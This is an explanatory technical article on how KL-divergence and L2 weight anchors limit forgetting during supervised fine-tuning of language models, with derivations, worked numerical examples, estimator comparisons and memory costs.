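# KL and L2 anchors in supervised fine-tuning of language models

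## What does fine-tuning damage, and what does it mean to anchor a model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example answers so that it learns to give similar ones. Companies and researchers use it to specialize a general model in a field such as medicine or finance. But the fine-tuned model often gets worse at things it could do before, including things unrelated to the new examples. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

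Two simple remedies add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The KL anchor penalises changes in the model's next-token predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. The L2 anchor, or L2-SP (for "starting point"), penalises moving the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, away from their starting values. Both are anchors because they pull the model back towards a fixed reference. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, whether it has only been trained on raw text or is already a working assistant.

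### Tokens, probabilities and the SFT loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. At every position it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary held only "tea", "coffee" and "water", and the text so far were "She drank a cup of". Logits of 1.61, 1.39 and 0 have exponentials of about 5, 4 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

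An SFT dataset pairs prompts with good answers. For each answer token, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to that token and takes minus its logarithm. If the correct next token is "tea", the toy model's loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it is "water", the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The loss for a whole answer is the average of these terms:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

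Here θ stands for the weights, R for the positions of the answer tokens, $x_t$ for the correct token at position t, and $x_{<t}$ for all the text before it. This quantity is the negative log-likelihood of the answer, also called the cross-entropy. Pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text, minimises the same quantity over every token.

The preceding text $x_{<t}$ always comes from the dataset, so the model predicts each token from the correct previous tokens, even where it would have written something else. The prompt stays in the input but contributes no terms to the loss. Sebastian Raschka gives the usual reason for this masking. Without it, in a record with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 answer tokens, about 95% of the loss terms would reward the model for reproducing the user's words. Training repeatedly computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every trainable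 weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

### Forgetting

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, on worked solutions to science problems. Its science score rose from 60.2 to 77.6, but its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 91.5 to 36.6. Its average over five general benchmarks fell from 81.0 to 55.5.

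The SFT loss has no term for any of those benchmarks, so two sets of weights that solve the science problems equally well can have the same loss even if only one of them writes working programs. Because the same weights produce both kinds of output, a step that improves the science answers also shifts predictions on program code, without the loss penalizing the change. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem as new data changing the model's predictions on old data, and treats keeping those predictions fixed as the natural remedy.

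Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the damage to the mismatch between the current training data and everything the model learned from earlier. The more consecutive steps a model is trained on the current data alone, the less likely those steps are to suit the old tasks as well. Chavan and colleagues' science runs fit this account. When they trained for five passes over the data instead of two, the science score was slightly lower, at 76.1, and the general average fell further, to 47.1.

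Some fine-tuning does less harm. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) found low-to-moderate forgetting overall after SFT or reinforcement learning on base models, along with gains in mathematics and logic. For models that had already had instruction training, the effects were small when the new dataset was small and mixed when it was large. Harmon counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. This count includes losses that an average can hide when new correct answers offset them.

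A lower score also doesn't show what happened inside the model. Chavan and colleagues note that their tuned models often stopped producing code that compiles, or stopped following the requested output format. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several analyses which suggest that some of the decline comes from changes in how a model accesses knowledge it still has. "Forgetting" and its opposite, retention, therefore describe behaviour. Retention is how much of the base model's performance on other tasks survives. Judging a fine-tuning run requires looking at both retention and task fit, which is how well the model does what the new data teach. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measures task fit as the gain in accuracy on the target task and retention as the average drop in accuracy on the others.

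### Measuring a change in predictions

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes. For distributions p and q over a vocabulary,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters, because the distribution on the left supplies the averaging weights. Let p be the reference model's prediction from the example above, and suppose that fine-tuning on a tea merchant's catalogue has changed it to q:

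| Next token | Reference p | Tuned q | p ln(p/q) | q ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.294 | 0.529 |
| coffee | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.597 | −0.134 |
| water | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.230 | −0.023 |
| Sum | | | 0.533 | 0.372 |

The fourth column sums to the forward KL, KL(reference ‖ tuned), which is 0.533 nats. The fifth sums to the reverse KL, KL(tuned ‖ reference), which is 0.372 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

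The gap between forward and reverse KL widens when one model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the other. Suppose the tuned model lowers the probability of "water" to 0.0001 and adds the difference to "coffee". The forward KL rises to 0.952, because the reference model still gives "water" a probability of 0.1. The reverse KL barely changes, to 0.390, because the tuned model now gives "water" almost no weight in the average.

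In the opposite case, the reference model predicts 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and the tuned model predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The tuned model gives substantial probability to a token that was nearly impossible under the reference model. The forward KL is only 0.218, while the reverse KL is 0.883. *Regularization*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on training language models from human feedback, describes the two directions in the same way. Reverse KL is large when the new model gives high probability to tokens that were improbable under the reference model, and forward KL is large when the new model gives low probability to tokens that were likely under the reference model.

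"Forward KL" can refer to either the SFT loss or an anchor. At each position the dataset gives a single correct token, which is equivalent to a distribution with probability 1 on that token, so KL(data ‖ model) reduces to −ln of the model's probability for it. This is why Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, says that SFT minimises a forward KL. The target of that KL is the training data, while the target of a forward-KL anchor is the reference model. A run that uses both therefore has two targets, which differ wherever the new answers differ from what the base model would have written.

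### Measuring a change in weights

The L2 anchor ignores predictions altogether. It lines up the current weights θ with the starting weights θ₀, subtracts one from the other, and adds up the squares of the differences:

$$\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2 = \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

If three weights start at 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0 and end at 0.6, −1.0 and 1.7, the squared distance is 0.01 + 0 + 0.09, or 0.10. Squaring makes one large change add more than several small changes with the same total. A single weight that moves by 0.3 adds 0.09, while three weights that each move by 0.1 add 0.03 in total. Every weight counts equally, however much it affects the model's output.

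### The penalised objective

Both anchors enter training in the same way:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The experimenter chooses the strength coefficient λ, which some papers write as β. When λ is zero, the formula is plain SFT. As λ grows, the model stays closer to the reference but fits the task less well, and at very high values it hardly changes.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on a small synthetic dataset. The experimenters feared this would damage what the models knew from pretraining, so for every weight update they drew 100 sentences from a pool of 10,000, about two thirds from Wikipedia and the rest from books, and added λ times the KL between the tuned and original models' predictions on those sentences to the loss. Riemer and colleagues use the same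 formula but compute the KL on the fine-tuning examples themselves. An anchor on predictions always requires a choice between task text (the fine-tuning examples) and replay text (material that resembles what the base model learned from), while an anchor on weights needs no text.

Anchoring a model's outputs with a KL penalty can give quite different results from anchoring its weights with an L2 penalty. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, together with all their connections, leaves the function it computes unchanged, so the KL is zero on every possible text, but the squared distance between the old and new weights may be large. Conversely, a small change to a few influential weights can alter many predictions while adding almost nothing to the squared distance. The KL penalty directly constrains predictions only on the text where it is computed. Other predictions are preserved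 only to the extent that they depend on the same weights in the same way.

The two penalties also have different units, so their coefficients are not comparable. The KL penalty is usually an average per token, and in the worked example it was about half a nat. The L2 penalty uses the squared distance between the weights, which is 80 if each of 8 billion weights moves by just 0.0001. A λ of 0.01 might be mild for one penalty and far too strong for the other.

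Neither anchor is standard practice. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training tool, lists no setting for a KL penalty or for distance from the starting weights, so anyone who wants an anchor has to add the loss term themselves. The tool does offer weight decay, an older technique that shrinks weights towards zero instead of their starting values, but it is off by default.

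### The KL term in reinforcement learning

KL penalties are also used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the model writes its own answers and a second model, the reward model, scores them by how much people would probably like them. Training aims to maximize the score minus λ times the reverse KL from a reference model.

That KL term is mainly there to stop the language model from exploiting the reward model. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model optimised hard against it can produce worthless text that scores well. Lambert's examples include endless repetition, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in wildly wrong answers. SFT has no reward model to exploit, so a KL penalty is useful there only if it preserves abilities the model already had.

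RLHF and SFT also compute the KL penalty on different text. RLHF uses samples that the model has just generated, so if the model starts to produce strange answers, the penalty includes those answers. SFT normally uses text fixed in advance, so a strange answer that appears nowhere in that text adds nothing to the penalty directly.

The two purposes overlap. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes KL penalties as a common way to limit forgetting in reinforcement learning too. Yet several recent recipes have dropped the KL term. Lambert cites GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. He also observes that rewards from automatic checking are much less prone to exploitation than reward models. Those decisions are weak evidence about SFT, where the answers come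 from outside the model. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, mainly because it trains on the model's own answers, and that the KL term contributes little to the difference.

### LoRA

Much fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-32 addition to it has about 262,000 trainable numbers, split between a 4,096 by 32 matrix and a 32 by 4,096 matrix. Riemer and colleagues used rank 32 on some of the matrices in their models, and the trainable parameters made up less than 0.5% of the model's size.

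LoRA's small addition can still do serious damage, because the product BA has as many entries as W and can change every weight in it. LoRA limits the rank of the change, meaning the number of independent directions in which it can act, but not its size. Riemer and colleagues found severe forgetting with LoRA after training on only 1,000 examples per task. LoRA does make a KL penalty need less memory, since switching off the addition gives back the reference model and no second copy has to be kept.

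## How is a token-level KL penalty computed, and what does it do to each prediction?

SFT examples are fixed in advance, so one forward pass through the tuned model and one through the reference model produce all the predictions that a KL penalty compares.

### One training step

The training program feeds the same batch of tokens, prompts and answers together, to both models. The log-softmax function converts each model's logits to log-probabilities by subtracting from each logit the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. At each answer position the program then computes the SFT loss and the KL, summed over the whole vocabulary. It averages both over the answer positions, multiplies the average KL by λ and adds it to the SFT loss:

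```
logits_p = tuned(tokens)                   # records gradients
with no_gradients():
    logits_q = reference(tokens)           # frozen copy

logp = log_softmax(logits_p[:-1])          # position t predicts token t+1
logq = log_softmax(logits_q[:-1])
target, mask = tokens[1:], is_answer[1:]   # mask is 1 on answer tokens, else 0

nll = -logp[target]
kl  = sum_over_vocab(exp(logq) * (logq - logp))      # forward KL
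# kl = sum_over_vocab(exp(logp) * (logp - logq))     # reverse KL

loss = sum(mask * (nll + lam * kl)) / sum(mask)
loss.backward()                            # gradients for the tuned model only
optimizer.step()
```

The sum at each position is exact, but it is not the KL between the models' distributions over whole answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies that whole-answer KL in reinforcement learning, where it can't be computed exactly because there are too many possible answers. SFT avoids this problem by taking the text before each position from a dataset, so the result depends on the text used.

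Published penalties differ in the direction of the KL, which changes the gradient and therefore the model that training produces. *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds the forward KL on every assistant token in recorded runs of software agents. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) adds the reverse KL with λ = 0.1, and Riemer and colleagues also use the reverse direction.

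### The push on each logit

Here p is the tuned model's distribution at one position, q is the reference model's, and y is the demonstrated token, the one in the dataset. (The tea example used p and q the other way round.) The gradient of a loss with respect to a logit is how fast the loss rises as that logit rises, and training moves the logit in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Raising the logit $z_v$ of token v raises that token's own log-probability and lowers everyone's by $p_v$, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. In symbols, $\partial \ln p_i / \partial z_v = 1[i=v] - p_v$, where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For the SFT loss, −ln $p_y$, this gives

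$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - 1[v=y]$$

In the forward KL, only the terms $-q_i \ln p_i$ depend on the tuned model. The q's sum to 1, so

$$\frac{\partial\, \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_v} = -\lambda\sum_i q_i\,(1[i=v]-p_v) = \lambda\,(p_v - q_v)$$

In the reverse KL the tuned model's probabilities also supply the averaging weights, so the derivative has to include the change in those weights:

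$$\frac{\partial\, \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_v} = \lambda\sum_i p_i\,(1[i=v]-p_v)\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}+1\right) = \lambda\,p_v\left(\ln\frac{p_v}{q_v} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

Here are the numbers for the tea merchant's model, with "tea" as the demonstrated token and λ = 1:

| Token | Reference q | Tuned p | SFT gradient | Forward KL gradient | Reverse KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
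| tea | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.100 | 0.400 | 0.194 |
| coffee | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.090 | −0.310 | −0.168 |
| water | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.010 | −0.090 | −0.027 |

The SFT loss still pushes "tea" up, but either penalty pushes it down harder. The penalties differ most on "water", which the forward KL pushes up more than three times as strongly as the reverse KL. The reverse KL multiplies every push by $p_v$, so it barely raises a token that the tuned model now gives almost no probability. If the probability of "water" fell to one in a million, the forward KL would still push its logit up with a gradient of about 0.1, while the reverse KL's push would be about 0.00001.

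The reverse KL pushes harder than the forward KL on a token to which the reference model gave almost no probability. Suppose the tuned model again predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reference probability of the third token is 0.001. For that token, the forward gradient is 0.20 and the reverse gradient is 0.88.

At the start of training p equals q everywhere, so the KL gradient is zero in both directions. The first update is therefore a plain SFT update for any λ, and the penalty has an effect only once the model has drifted. If the logged KL on the first step is well above rounding error, the two models are not running identically, perhaps because one of them has dropout switched on. For small drift the two directions give nearly the same gradient, because $p_v\ln(p_v/q_v)$ is then close to $p_v - q_v$. The two gradients become more different as the drift grows.

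### Where the pushes balance

With the forward KL, the combined loss at one position is

$$-\ln p_y + \lambda\sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{p_v} = \text{constant} - \sum_v \left(1[v=y] + \lambda q_v\right)\ln p_v$$

The brackets sum to 1 + λ over the vocabulary. Dividing by that total turns them into a probability distribution:

$$r_v = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,1[v=y] + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,q_v$$

SFT with a forward KL penalty is cross-entropy training on a blended target, with the loss scaled by 1 + λ. The target puts weight 1/(1 + λ) on the demonstrated token and distributes the remaining λ/(1 + λ) across tokens in proportion to the base model's probabilities. Li and colleagues state this identity and call 1/(1 + λ) the supervision coefficient. It is the same at every position, regardless of how important the token is.

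Cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the target. So if training could fit every context freely, the demonstrated token's probability would end at $p_y = (1+\lambda q_y)/(1+\lambda)$.

For the reverse KL, set the total gradient to zero. Every token other than y must satisfy

$$\ln\frac{p_v}{q_v} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the same for all of them, so they all shrink by a common factor, $(1-p_y)/(1-q_y)$. For the demonstrated token the same condition gives

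$$\ln\frac{p_y}{q_y} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{1}{\lambda p_y}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the KL:

$$\ln\frac{p_y}{1-p_y} - \ln\frac{q_y}{1-q_y} = \frac{1}{\lambda p_y}$$

The left-hand side is the change in the log-odds of the demonstrated token. The equation has no closed-form solution for $p_y$, but a few lines of code compute it numerically.

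In both directions the other tokens keep their old proportions to one another. At the optimum, then, forward and reverse KL differ only in how much probability they let the demonstrated token take. Suppose the base model gave it 0.01:

| λ | Optimal $p_y$, forward KL | Optimal $p_y$, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.276 |
| 0.5 | 0.670 | 0.454 |
| 0.2 | 0.835 | 0.819 |
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.996 |
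| 0.05 | 0.953 | above 0.99999 |

At λ = 1, the reverse KL constrains the model much more than the forward KL does. At λ = 0.1 it barely constrains the model, leaving a total probability of 0.004 for all the other tokens, compared with 0.09 under the forward KL. The two curves cross near λ = 0.19, so which direction is stricter at the same coefficient depends on λ.

The optimal probability of the demonstrated token also depends on its probability under the base model. Under the forward KL, the optimum is always at least 1/(1 + λ). Under the reverse KL, it has no such lower bound and keeps falling as the base probability falls. With λ = 1 and a base probability of 0.5, the optimum is 0.75 for the forward KL and 0.782 for the reverse. With a base probability of 0.0001, it is 0.500 for the forward KL and 0.136 for the reverse. A reverse penalty therefore most limits learning on the demonstrations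 that are least likely under the base model, which may be the new material.

This analysis assumes that training can set the prediction in each context independently and that each context has a single demonstrated continuation. Where several examples share a context, as can happen at the first word of an answer, the relative frequencies of their demonstrated next tokens replace the single token as the target. More importantly, all contexts share the same weights, and training usually stops after a few passes, so the loss pulls each prediction towards its optimum but the model may never reach it.

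Some papers scale the loss differently. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) weights the SFT loss by 1 − λ and a reverse KL by λ, so its λ of 0.1 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.111 in the usual form. Each training step uses only one of the two terms, the KL with probability λ and the SFT loss otherwise, which gives the same weighting on average. The KL also covers whole strings, so it grows with length and its coefficient is not comparable with a per-token one.

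### Speech recognisers and image classifiers

Forward-KL anchors predate today's language models. In *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2013), Yu, Yao and colleagues adapted a general speech recogniser using small amounts of new speech. The network had thousands of outputs, one for each senone (a small unit of sound in its context), and so many weights that a small adaptation set could easily distort them. They added a KL term that kept the adapted network's senone probabilities close to the original's, and observed that this amounted to changing the training target.

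*Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model* (2018) gives the target as (1 − ρ) times the correct label plus ρ times the original network's prediction. This is the blended target above with ρ = λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 corresponds to ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 to ρ = 0.091. The paper also contrasts this method with an L2 anchor.

Yu and colleagues reported relative error reductions of 2% to 30% over the unadapted recogniser, on tasks that included Xbox voice search and lecture transcription. Those figures measure how well the adapted recogniser did on those tasks, but not how much it forgot about other speech.

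In *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), Li and Hoiem made retention the main purpose. They wanted to teach an image classifier new categories when its original training images were no longer available. Before training, they ran the original network on each new image and recorded its probabilities for the old categories. They then trained the network to predict the new labels while reproducing the recorded probabilities. A coefficient $\lambda_o$, usually 1, weighted the loss term for matching the recorded probabilities, and raising it favoured the old task over the new one.

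Their penalty was a cross-entropy on softened probabilities. They raised each probability to the power 1/T, with T = 2, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. This turns 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so small probabilities count for more. Other reasonable measures of similarity worked nearly as well, so they concluded that the exact measure was not crucial. They also warned that images for the new task might represent the old task's images poorly.

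The language-model case is harder because the demonstrated answer and the base model's probabilities apply to the same distribution over the vocabulary. Li and Hoiem gave the new categories their own outputs, with a separate distribution, so a network could in principle match both the new labels and the recorded probabilities perfectly. A language model can't match both at any position where the demonstrated answer differs from what the base model would have written, so the blended target is a compromise between them.

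### Estimating the KL from one token

Many implementations skip the sum over the vocabulary and estimate the KL from the probabilities of a single token. The habit comes from reinforcement learning, where the program has answers that the model has just sampled and often stores only the log-probability of each sampled token. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimators for this case, k1, k2 and k3. Each uses the ratio r = q/p for a token drawn from the tuned model:

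| Estimator | Value for the sampled token | Average value | Average gradient as a loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln r | reverse KL | zero |
| k2 | ½(ln r)² | close to the reverse KL if drift is small | gradient of the reverse KL |
| k3 | r − 1 − ln r | reverse KL | gradient of the forward KL |

k1 is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative whenever the sampled token has become less likely than it was. k3 adds r − 1, which averages to zero and makes every value non-negative. Schulman tried all three on a pair of normal distributions whose true KL was 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true KL was 0.5 the gap nearly closed, to 2 for k1 and about 1.7 for the others, but k2 was now 25% too high on average.

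An estimator can give an accurate KL value and still have the wrong gradient, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled token as fixed and leaves out how the weights affect which tokens the model samples. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient of k1 then averages to zero, so as a loss term it adds noise and no anchoring. In their reinforcement learning runs on Qwen2.5-7B, k1 in the loss made training unstable at coefficients of 0.1 and 1. For k3 they derive a gradient of −r times the gradient of ln p. When this is averaged over the tuned model's probabilities at a given position, the p in the denominator of r cancels and leaves the gradient of the forward KL, so a program that puts k3 in the loss trains on the forward KL even though the value it logs estimates the reverse KL.

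*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) and *KDRL* (2025) both find that k2, by contrast, has a biased value but the correct reverse-KL gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports the value of k3 and trains with the gradient of k2.

SFT can avoid this issue by taking the full sum, since both models already compute every logit. If memory is short, SFT can instead estimate the forward KL by drawing one token from the reference model at each position and using −ln p for that token. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested this single-token estimate in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions, by repeating its experiments on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with three seeds and 150 training steps. The patterns matched those from the full sum, and the learning rate was still the main influence on forgetting. The sampling noise may therefore matter little, at least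 in short runs on a small model, provided the tokens come from the right distribution.

In vocabularies of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, most tokens contribute almost nothing to the KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) therefore proposes summing exactly over the k most probable tokens and estimating the rest from one sampled token. The top k must come from the distribution that weights the average, which is the tuned model for the reverse KL and the reference model for the forward KL. Vieira and colleagues sample text from the current model and use a lower-variance estimator from *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*.

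### Estimators applied to dataset tokens

SFT trains on demonstrated tokens, which were sampled from neither the tuned model nor the reference model. According to PyTorch's documentation page *k3_kl_token_estimate*, k3 is still non-negative on such tokens but estimates neither KL. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.sft* nevertheless includes an optional SFT anchor that applies k3 to these tokens, the assistant's replies in the training data.

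A short calculation shows what such an anchor does. With $r = q_y/p_y$, the gradient of k3 on the demonstrated token is the SFT gradient multiplied by −(1 − r). Adding λ times k3 to the SFT loss therefore gives

$$\left[1 - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{q_y}{p_y}\right)\right]\left(p_v - 1[v=y]\right)$$

This is the SFT gradient multiplied by the factor in square brackets. At λ = 0.1, the value in PyTorch's usage example, that factor falls from 1 to no less than 0.9 as the demonstrated token becomes more probable, so the anchor slows learning on that token by at most a tenth. For any λ up to 1, the optimum is still $p_y = 1$, the same as with no anchor, whereas the full forward KL at λ = 0.1 has its optimum at 0.910. Above λ = 1, the anchor abruptly becomes much more restrictive. At λ = 2, it stops the demonstrated token's probability from rising beyond twice its base value.

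This anchor also doesn't measure how probability shifts among the other tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose "tea" is the demonstrated token and its probability stays at 0.5, while "coffee" falls from 0.4 to 0.01 and "water" rises from 0.1 to 0.49. The k3 penalty is zero, even though the forward KL is 1.32 nats.

*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes a large commercial model trained with this kind of anchor. The company Writer fine-tuned GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, to use software tools. The training objective adapts a method from *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies each token's SFT loss by the probability that the model currently gives the token, treated as a constant, so improbable tokens have less influence. It then adds a forward KL over the full distribution, with λ = 0.05.

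Du and colleagues keep the weighting, set λ to 0.1 and replace the full KL with k3 on the demonstrated tokens. They label the penalty KL(reference ‖ tuned), which understates the change. The ratio they use would estimate KL(tuned ‖ reference) on tokens sampled from the tuned model, but on demonstrated tokens it estimates neither KL. They do say that they evaluate the penalty on the target tokens and that it acts as a per-token anchor.

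With the probability weighting, the upward push on the demonstrated token's logit is

$$(1-p_y)\left(p_y - \lambda + \frac{\lambda q_y}{p_y}\right)$$

If the base probability $q_y$ is above λ/4, the push is positive at every value of $p_y$ below 1, so the anchor never stops the token's rise. If $q_y$ is below λ/4, the push reaches zero soon after training starts. At λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.025, and a token with a base probability of 0.01 would stop rising at about 0.011. The full forward KL with the same weighting and λ would let it rise to 0.90. This anchor would therefore nearly freeze the demonstration tokens to which the base model gave the lowest probability, but would not stop the others from rising, if each context could be fitted freely.

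The run was probably far from either limit. Writer trained for a single pass at a very low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A model had also written the training answers after seeing an outline of a successful solution, so very improbable tokens may have been fairly rare. The published benchmark scores compare Palmyra x6 with Writer's previous default model and other companies' models, but not with plain SFT on the same base, so they can't show how much the anchor contributed.

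### Compute and memory

The penalty needs one extra forward pass per step, through the reference model. Riemer and colleagues put the total compute at 1.5 times that of ordinary full fine-tuning, counting a backward pass as equal to a forward pass. Engineers more often count a backward pass as two forward passes, which lowers the figure to about 1.33 times.

In full fine-tuning the reference model also takes up memory, which LoRA largely avoids. But with LoRA the frozen layers after the first adapted layer still have to run twice, because the two passes carry different intermediate values from that layer onwards. Riemer and colleagues suggest that the second pass adds little computation with LoRA, which therefore seems too optimistic.

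Chen, Zhuang and colleagues describe the memory problem in full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-weight model. At two bytes per weight, one copy takes 64 GB and two take 128 GB, on GPUs with 141 GB each. Gradients, optimiser state and intermediate values push the total over the limit. The usual solution is a tool such as DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which splits a model across GPUs and gathers each layer only when needed. But ZeRO-3 is designed for a single model that runs forwards and then backwards. When they added a second model that only runs forwards, their training runs often hung or ran out of memory.

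They split only the tuned model across eight GPUs and kept a complete copy of the reference model on each. Memory use per GPU started at about 67 GB, rose to about 87 GB during the reference model's pass, and exceeded 90 GB while both sets of logits were held. The backward pass brought it to 101.37 GB, for sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. They also deleted each large intermediate result as soon as the next stage no longer needed it.

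On long sequences, the logits themselves take up a lot of memory. Palmyra x6 has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens, and Writer trained it on sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. One model's logits for a sequence of that length have about 10.2 billion entries, which take 41 GB at four bytes each, and a full KL requires logits from two models. The standard remedy is chunking, which processes perhaps 1,024 positions at a time. The program keeps each model's final hidden states, the much shorter vectors from which it computes the logits. For each chunk, it computes both models' logits, adds the chunk's KL to a running total and discards the logits, then recomputes them during the backward pass. Each model's logits take about 0.63 GB per chunk.

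Another option is to run the reference model once before training and store its predictions, as Li and Hoiem did. These take little space for an image classifier with a modest number of categories, but a vocabulary of 154,880 at two bytes per entry requires about 310 GB per million tokens of text. *KDRL*, which trains a student model to match a teacher, saves memory by keeping only the teacher's K largest logits and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. An anchor built this way has a small flaw because the stored distribution gives zero probability to every token outside the top K. A forward KL therefore pushes those tokens down from the first step, before the model has drifted from the reference.

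## How is a squared-distance penalty on the weights applied, and what does it hold still?

To apply an L2 anchor, the training program keeps a copy of the starting weights and pulls each weight back toward its starting value in proportion to how far it has moved. Unlike a KL penalty, this needs no second forward pass.

### The pull on one weight

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, write the penalised loss with a factor of ½, as most papers do:

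$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

The ½ cancels the 2 from differentiating the square, so the penalty's gradient for weight i is $\lambda(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})$. A penalty written without the ½ gives the same anchor when its coefficient is $\lambda/2$.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and a weight has moved from 0.5 to 0.6. The penalty's gradient is then 0.001, which pushes the weight back toward 0.5. At 0.7 the gradient would be twice as large. At the starting point it is zero, so the L2 anchor, like a KL penalty, has no effect on the first update.

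Ordinary weight decay is the same formula with θ₀ set to zero. Its gradient for the weight at 0.6 is 0.006, and it also pulls a weight that is still at its starting value of 0.5 toward zero. Weight decay therefore slowly changes weights that the new task doesn't use, while the L2 anchor leaves them unchanged.

### How far each direction moves

A simple approximation shows where the pull and the task balance. Along one direction in weight space, let the task loss be $\frac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta_*)^2$. It is lowest at θ\*, and the curvature h measures how steeply it rises on either side. Setting the total gradient to zero gives

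$$h(\theta-\theta_*)+\lambda(\theta-\theta_0)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta-\theta_0=\frac{h}{h+\lambda}\,(\theta_*-\theta_0)$$

The weight moves a fraction h/(h+λ) of the way to the task's optimum. The distance left over costs some of the possible reduction in task loss, a share equal to (λ/(h+λ))². With λ = 1:

| Curvature h | Share of the distance moved | Share of the loss reduction given up |
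|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 98% |

With many weights, the same formula applies along each principal direction of the curvature, and each of these directions usually combines many weights. The anchor mostly stops movement in directions of low curvature. The main argument for it is that even a long move in those directions improves the task only slightly and may damage something else.

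But h describes only the new task, so the formula doesn't account for which directions matter to old abilities. Suppose that two directions both have h = 1 and an optimum at distance 1, and that an old ability's loss has curvature 100 along the first and 0 along the second. With λ = 1, the model moves halfway to the optimum in both. The first move raises the old ability's loss by ½ × 100 × 0.25, or 12.5, and the second does no harm. Raising λ to 9 cuts the damage to 0.5, but it also gives up 81% of the available task improvement in both directions, including the harmless one. Fisher-weighted versions of the penalty are meant to distinguish such directions.

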